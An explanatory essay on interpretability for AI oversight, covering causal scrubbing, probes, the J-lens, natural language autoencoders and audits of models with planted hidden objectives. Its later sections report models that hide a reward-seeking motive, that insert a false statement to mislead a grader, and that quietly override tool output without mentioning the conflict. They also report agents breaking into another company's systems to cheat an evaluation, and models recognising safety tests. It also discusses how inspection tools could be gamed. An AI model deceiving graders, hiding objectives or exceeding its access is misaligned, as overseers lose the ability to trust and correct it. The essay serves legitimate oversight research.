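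Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The explanation must state which parts of the model matter and what each one calculates. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers. In the explanation being tested, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either answer was yes, and the third number and part C make no difference.

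Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should work just as well as its activation on the original input, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's activation on (8, 0, 4) would not work, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm makes every swap the hypothesis allows, choosing the other inputs at random, and repeats this many times. If the network performs much worse, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

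For example, A might actually check whether the first number is above 6. Replacing 5 with 8 would then change A's output, and the network's output would also change whenever the second number was small. But if the data contains no first numbers between 3 and 6, the false hypothesis passes. An explanation can therefore pass on a million ordinary inputs and still be wrong about a rare trigger. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, and a very vague one passes easily because it allows few swaps.

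But the standard is hard to meet for specific explanations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small circuits in language models trained to have few non-zero weights, which should make them unusually easy to read. The circuits kept working when the researchers replaced all activations outside them with their averages, but they were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The researchers argue that using averages is more likely to make a circuit look worse than it is than to make it look better. Removing the circuits destroyed performance, which makes it less likely that the rest of the network was performing the task.

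### When several explanations pass

Several different circuits can pass the same test perfectly. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Parts A and B each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part produces the right output every time when the other is switched off. Both are therefore perfect circuits, and they are the same size, so preferring the simpler circuit doesn't settle which to choose.

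A different experiment can distinguish between these explanations. If the input is 0 and researchers force B to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out "only A matters" because that explanation predicts 0. Forcing A to 1 instead rules out "only B matters" in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both fits the results. An overseer who wanted to disable a dangerous behaviour would need to know this, because removing A alone would not stop it.

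The problem also arises in networks that nobody designed to show it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. These networks are small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a related result for pretrained language models from three families. The researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would present as the explanation. Alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer, and became less common as confidence rose.

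Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so there is always more than one. "It detects cars" and "it detects windows above wheels" can both be true of the same circuit. Two explanations conflict only if they predict different results for some input or intervention. An overseer then needs to know which prediction is right.

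*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens when a developer submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence. When the researchers varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, the conclusions did not hold, and the resulting circuits behaved differently when tested. A developer could therefore choose the analysis that gives the most reassuring circuit without breaking any accepted rule, unless the regulator fixes the choices in advance or asks for results under all of them.

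## How are a language model's activations turned into words?

Interpreting an attribution graph can take a person hours, which is too slow for an overseer with thousands of transcripts to review. Other tools work from a single activation vector, the list of numbers in one token's residual stream at one layer. The simplest is the linear probe, which scores the vector for one named property. The J-lens lists words that the vector tends to make the model say, and a natural language autoencoder describes the vector in a few short paragraphs.

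### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to detect one property. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model represents a passage as French. They run the model on labelled French and English passages and record the vectors. If each vector had only two numbers, the French average might be (4, 1) and the English average (0, 3). One simple probe uses the difference between the averages, (4, −2), as its weights. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 2), scores 4 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 4, so the probe classifies anything above 4 as French. A new vector of (3, 2) scores 8, so the probe classifies it as French.

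The overseer can measure the probe's error rate on labelled passages kept out of training, but this won't expose a bias that those passages share with the training set. If every French passage in both sets was a recipe and no English one was, the probe might detect recipes instead of French and still score well. There are also properties that a probe can't detect by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold. For example, if a property holds when exactly one of two numbers is high, no choice of weights and threshold separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

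A correct probe can still mislead, because it may recover information that the model encodes but never uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, makes this point.

### What the J-lens computes

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, needs no labelled examples. It builds on an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, turning the residual stream into token scores, to earlier layers. This works near the end of the model, but layers further back represent things differently, so the words that come out make little sense.

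The J-lens first translates the earlier vector into the form that the last layer uses. To build the translation for layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers calculated how a small change to the stream there would change the last layer's stream, at the same token and at every later one. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts and over all positions t′ ≥ t

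Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t. The reading for a vector h is then

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for turning the final stream into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step that the model also applies.

For example, suppose that raising one number in the stream by 0.1 raises the final score for "spider" by 0.3 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another. The rates are 3 and 1, which average 2. If that number is 4 on a new prompt, it contributes 8 to the score for "spider", before any rescaling. Averaging matters because the rate on a single prompt also depends on how the model uses the concept in that prompt. The average leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say the word, now or later.

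### Unspoken steps in a model's reasoning

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked near the top of the J-lens list, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the vectors and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

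Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step, swaps like this produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is the same kind of evidence as the change from Austin to Sacramento, but nobody had to train a transcoder or group features by hand. The lens can also show several steps in order. As Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the list showed 21 first, then 42, then 49 in the final layers.

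### What the J-lens misses

At any point, only about 25 words are active above chance level, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activation vectors (how much the vectors differ from their average). That small part has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part that the J-lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing it with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so on 5%.

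Other behaviour hardly depends on that part. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model handled a Spanish passage, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although its choice of a famous author in the passage's language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. In another test, a model broke its lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens list. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the length of a line.

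This is the most serious gap for an overseer, because if training has made a harmful habit as automatic as breaking lines, the habit may never appear in the list. The researchers give this as one reason they do not claim that monitoring with the J-lens would be enough.

The list format loses information too. Each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases directly. But even a perfect list of concepts would not show how they relate. "User", "model" and "deceive" could mean that the user is deceiving the model or the reverse. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain no concepts to read or the lens fails to read them. The researchers also can't make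 sense of some readings from later layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours feature directions in which a small change grows strongly and consistently as it spreads through the model. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects that cancel each other out, as adding up attributions can.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe a vector

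*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in whole sentences. It has two modules, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the vector from that description alone. If the prediction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the vector.

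The two modules train together to reduce the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (the same error if one always guessed the average vector)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7.

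Training starts with imitation, because an untrained verbaliser has never received such a vector as input and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the matching vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the descriptions. After this stage alone, the reconstructed vectors usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

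Reinforcement learning then improves the verbaliser. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and a description gets a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce the original vector from it. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, since the correct vector is known. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its original style. The autoencoders trained for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

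Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one on the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's own activations. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

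That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the model more likely to say it. A second test avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention a number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this connects the internal state to the choice. They object to calling the state a belief, because editing a representation of the instructions would have the same effect.

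### Do the descriptions contain anything new?

The researchers tested how informative the descriptions were in five settings where they knew something the vector should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Another model read only the description and tried to recover the information. Scores rose during training in all five settings, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

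Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests therefore show that training improves the descriptions, but not that an overseer learns more from them than from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on common benchmarks, a model that saw only the input text matched or beat earlier methods that read activations. The couplet is better evidence that descriptions can add to the transcript, because the planned rhyme was not in the text.

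The two modules might also have developed a private code that carried meaning in word order or punctuation. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The vectors rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

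Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can identify the vector for the reconstructor without being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" whenever a passage is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn to treat the king's name as a sign of Korean history and rebuild the vector well. The description then earns a high reward even when the passage never mentions Jungjong.

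Given a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, and the error rate stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than names or supposed quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated themes in the descriptions and give little weight to single details.

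*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the autoencoders' descriptions, a judge model picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three different names, all wrong, but correctly indicated that the passage was about to reveal someone's real name.

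The 76% to 93% range probably overstates the number of false claims, because Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it. A correct report of a plan the model had not expressed could fail that test. However, when they trained their own autoencoders, false claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders that started from different descriptions reached similar reconstruction scores, but some made more plausible claims than others. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

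Researchers have tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true one usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle particular cases. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. It treats this as separate from whether the claim is true, because a false claim can also pass the test. In the Jungjong example, removing the king's name would damage the reconstruction even though the claim is false.

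### Attempts to reduce the errors

The usual reward is part of the problem because it gives no credit for some true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. But the remaining two average to zero, which was already the reconstructor's best guess, so the verbaliser gets no reward for its accurate description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector to clean up. If the copy is (0.6, 0.7), knowing that the original was horizontal makes (1, 0) the obvious choice. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, though it did not eliminate them.

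In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbaliser draw on several layers and tokens at once, and made other changes that reduced false claims. They also found that long training can make an autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks, even though every score improves at first.

The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first recovers the source text from an activation vector, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. An overseer can read the recovered text to see where an error came from. But because the answers are based on that text, the method is best suited to finding out what the model read, which an overseer can usually see in the transcript.

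### Comparing the three tools

| | Linear probe | J-lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must know first | The property, with labelled examples | Nothing, but the concept needs a one-token name | Nothing |
| Result | One score | Ranked list of words | A few short paragraphs |
| Cost of preparing it | Collecting labels and fitting a small classifier | Averaging gradients over 1,000 prompts | Training two language models |
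| Cost of each reading | One weighted sum | One matrix multiplication, plus the usual conversion to words | About 500 tokens of writing |
| Main way to notice a wrong reading | Errors on labelled examples kept out of training | A swap that fails to change the answer | Conflict with the text, or an edit that has no effect |

These methods need very different amounts of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. After this training, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. A probe or the J-lens can cover every token with little extra compute.

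The autoencoder has the advantage that it can suggest something the overseer had not thought to look for. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about a vector, but the question itself can hint at an answer. If the overseer asks whether the model has inferred that a user is Russian, the oracle may guess a plausible answer from the question instead of reading it from the vector. Rewording a question changed the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by up to 10%. An autoencoder's mention of Russian is stronger evidence because no question prompted it.

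Wrong readings are hardest to notice when they concern the model's own thinking. A reader can check whether a passage mentions King Jungjong but can't confirm from the passage that the model suspects a test. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may infer things that the vector does not contain. A probe has much less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods. If descriptions repeatedly mention a suspected test, an overseer could collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect that state across many transcripts. The probe would not settle what the state is because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a representation of artificial-looking prompts would also separate tests from real use.

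### Words and pictures

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used pictures rather than written labels because labels lose detail and some things a network learns have no name. Words are better suited to a language model, which processes text, than to InceptionV1, which processes images. The J-lens researchers suggest that language models may tend to use representations tied to words because words are their only output and most of their input. They predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart.

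The reconstruction scores show roughly how much the descriptions lose. Even when they used several hundred tokens to describe one vector, the autoencoders for the Claude models left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Much of that could be unimportant, but as with sparse autoencoders, it could also include what an overseer is looking for.

A linear probe avoids part of this problem because it needs examples rather than a description. Someone with no word for the shimmer of light on rippling water could still train a probe to recognise it by sorting photographs. But they would have to know that the distinction existed, and an overseer may not know that.

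Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a version of the Distill objection. A model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if methods that work directly on the numbers can detect it. They are unsure whether an autoencoder would find such a trigger. If the trigger is something nobody can yet produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, an overseer couldn't train a probe on examples of it either.

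## Have inspections found faults in models?

Researchers can plant a fault in a model, ask someone else to find it, and check the answer against what they planted. They can also inspect a model that a developer plans to release. Nobody knows in advance what faults that model has, so the researchers need independent evidence that any fault they find is real.

### Dogs, cats and rifles

Olah's team at OpenAI, Clarity, was already playing auditing games of this kind in 2019. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the researcher looking for the planted change may use interpretability tools but may not look at the network's errors. One change the post suggests is making the network label any image that contains both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

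Testing could easily miss this fault because the network would still label dogs and cats correctly when they appear alone. InceptionV1's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and a tester would have to guess which pair matters. An inspector could start from the "rifle" score and look for what raises it. Suppose a neuron activates only when both a dog channel and a cat channel do, just as the toy stripe detector's output neuron needs both of its channels. If that neuron had a large positive weight to "rifle", the inspector could find the fault without looking at a photograph.

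The team wanted tools that catch faults reliably. The post gives no results. In later tests, Casper and colleagues planted flaws in an image classifier, and the results were discouraging.

### A model that plays to its grader

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a harder game for language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The game's target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly, even if this doesn't help the user.

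According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target acquired this objective in stages. It first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

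To win, an auditor must find the single objective behind dozens of odd behaviors. Noticing one of them, such as the model putting chocolate in everything, is not enough. Finding the objective matters for oversight because correcting only the behaviors already noticed leaves the source of the others in place.

Interpretability tools helped auditors win this game before 2026, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they worked by helping the auditor trace the behaviour to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that an AI agent acting as the auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder trained on the target's data may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating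 text. If so, these wins are weak evidence for inspection, because a developer can search training data directly and a real fault may not come from any particular document.

### Finding the motive without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could win the game by reading only the target's activations. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the paper that introduced the game. Across runs, they gave the agent different combinations of tools for questioning the target, searching training data, and using a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences.

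The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that included none of the invented documents, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some trace of them. This advantage is fair because a developer auditing its own model could also start from a copy.

In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the target model until the target showed one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The agent then read descriptions of the target's activations throughout the answer. Some of these included references to the habit as a known bias of reward models.

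| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | Found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs |
| Other interpretability tools, no training data | Found it in less than 3% of runs |
| Text from the first training stage | Searching worked well, and neither autoencoder helped |
| All training data | The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate, but the sparse autoencoder did not |

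The researchers had planted the motive, so they knew that a report naming it was correct. The first two rows are therefore good evidence that an auditor can use activations to find a motive without access to the training data. But even with the best tool, the agent failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit could help. If each run independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. But real runs may all miss the motive for the same reason, and the overseer would still have to recognise the one correct report among several wrong ones.

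The test was also easier than a real audit. The agent's instructions were to find the root cause of the target's misalignment, so it did not have to decide whether the target was misaligned. Because the test had only one target, the results do not show how often the agent would report a hidden motive in a harmless model.

The researchers also knew which layer to inspect, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the target model. They trained both autoencoders on that layer. In their other experiments, they had placed the autoencoders two thirds of the way through. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained at that depth often mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so an auditor who followed the researchers' usual practice on an unfamiliar model would probably have missed the motive.

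Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents given all the data tended to treat later training as the source of the problem and search mainly there, but the invented documents were in the first-stage text.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The researchers had extended an earlier set of grading rules to give credit for evidence from the target's internals, and two of them marked 22 reports by hand to check the grader. Extending the rules was reasonable, but with both new rules and a new auditor, these success rates are not directly comparable with those of Bricken and colleagues.

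### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

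They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In every case, descriptions mentioned the new language long before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that the switches might come from training examples that pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model could learn from such examples to guess a user's "real" language from tiny clues.

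The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind. This is strong confirmation, because the descriptions prompted the search and the data exists independently of the autoencoder. It would be stronger if a model trained without those examples did not switch languages.

### A correct answer and a false report

Automated behavioural tests had also shown that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

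The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. These features had more influence on the final answer than the feature for the tool's result, which ended in 92.

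The graph confirms where the number came from, but an overseer would also want to know whether the model meant to mislead the user. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but the graph does not test it.

### Did the model recognise the tests?

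Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in staged situations where it could do harm. In one, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. If the model has recognised the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

In a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes declined without mentioning a test, even though one description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions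 themselves and agreed with the grader on 97%.

| Source of the responses | Share counted as test-aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing tests, so the descriptions had a good reason to mention tests. The share was above 5% in ten of the 16 kinds of test, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its responses.

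Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They first checked that it differed between tests and real use. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

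In the last check, they recorded how the model's activations differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding a small amount of this difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention, but they don't establish exactly what the model had recognised. The name of the benchmark appeared in some descriptions of SWE-bench responses. A model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without suspecting that anyone is checking whether it behaves well, and only that suspicion would undermine a safety test. The second check can't show which of these happened, because rewriting a prompt removes the benchmark format along with any cues that behaviour is being tested.

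The percentages are also useful only for comparison. If a description wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 tokens, about 4.9% of responses would be counted as test-aware by mistake with 50 tokens per response, and about 1% with ten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary and that a score of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. One reason is that the descriptions covered only 50 of the thousands of tokens in a response. But the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote it. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model believed a test was real.

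### Cheating and how to catch it

Anthropic also used the descriptions when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and saw the added line as a way to mislead the grader, although it wrote none of this reasoning down.

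Anyone can confirm from the program that the model broke the rule and included a false statement, but its motive is harder to confirm. The experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to earn a reward shows that a model can respond to a grader without mentioning it. But that experiment used a different model, whose choice between odd and even numbers changed with small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

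Cheating of this kind is called reward hacking, and it has had serious consequences outside training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI's leaders spoke repeatedly with Goodfire that summer, as staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused several security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

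Goodfire's researchers found a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it. A probe takes little enough compute to run constantly, so it could flag reward hacking while an agent is still working. The paper's title goes further than a probe can show, because the signal might reflect a model's knowledge that it is cheating or just the presence of a loophole. Testing the probe on tasks where a model could cheat but does not would help to distinguish the two. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

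### When a simpler method does as well

A tool can find real faults and still not be worth using if a simpler one finds them too. Sparse autoencoders have the weakest record by this standard. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In the auditing game, they also did not reliably raise the agents' success rate with any combination of tools. They revealed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected those habits.

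Linear probes are simple and also work on activations, so this result does not count against all inspection. But an overseer must know what to look for to use a probe. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to help when the overseer does not know, and they failed to do so in the auditing game.

Natural language autoencoders did better in the game, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that they were not currently the most practical way to build an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about a vector. They turned their verbaliser into an oracle and compared it with a model that had first learned a much simpler task, reproducing the last few words before a given activation. The simpler preparation often worked about as well and needed less computing power.

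An overseer could look for unspoken test awareness simply by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for reading activations instead, because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed while answering, and a deceptive model may lie. Both are good reasons, but neither is an experimental result. The researchers also accept that a linear probe might be enough to detect test awareness.

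### Who is allowed to look inside?

Anthropic's own staff audited its models, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without access to the models' activations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions.

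*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six people from METR have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This access could well include tools for reading activations, since Anthropic uses such tools in its own audits. But access to internal systems does not necessarily include permission to inspect a model's weights and activations.

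Access also does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. An inspection of a model's internals could easily raise the same concern.

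On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
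| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals |

Access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, does not establish that METR examined the model's internals. METR's terms refer to sampling, which means generating outputs, and someone can do that without seeing any weights or activations. Goodfire is the only one of the four explicitly tasked with analysing internals.

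The programme also falls short of an earlier promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, may ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people, and they may also explain publicly what limited their work.

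Goodfire can look inside OpenAI's models, but it is the least like an independent auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, is one of its backers.

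## Would inspection still work on a model that had been optimised to pass it?

The target model in the auditing game had learned to hide its motive in conversation, but nobody had trained it to hide that motive from a natural language autoencoder. Inspection is harder when developers train a model to get good readings, or when the model itself tries to appear safe. A tool's gameability is how much of its value it loses under such optimisation pressure.

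### Training a model to get good readings

Nearly all the techniques in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) are differentiable, so a training algorithm can work backwards through them and adjust the model's weights to change what the display shows. Developers can therefore train a model on feedback about its process. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah compared this with asking students to show their work. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned that optimising a model to look right in an interface could end with "the model fooling us", which can happen even if the model doesn't intend to fool anyone.

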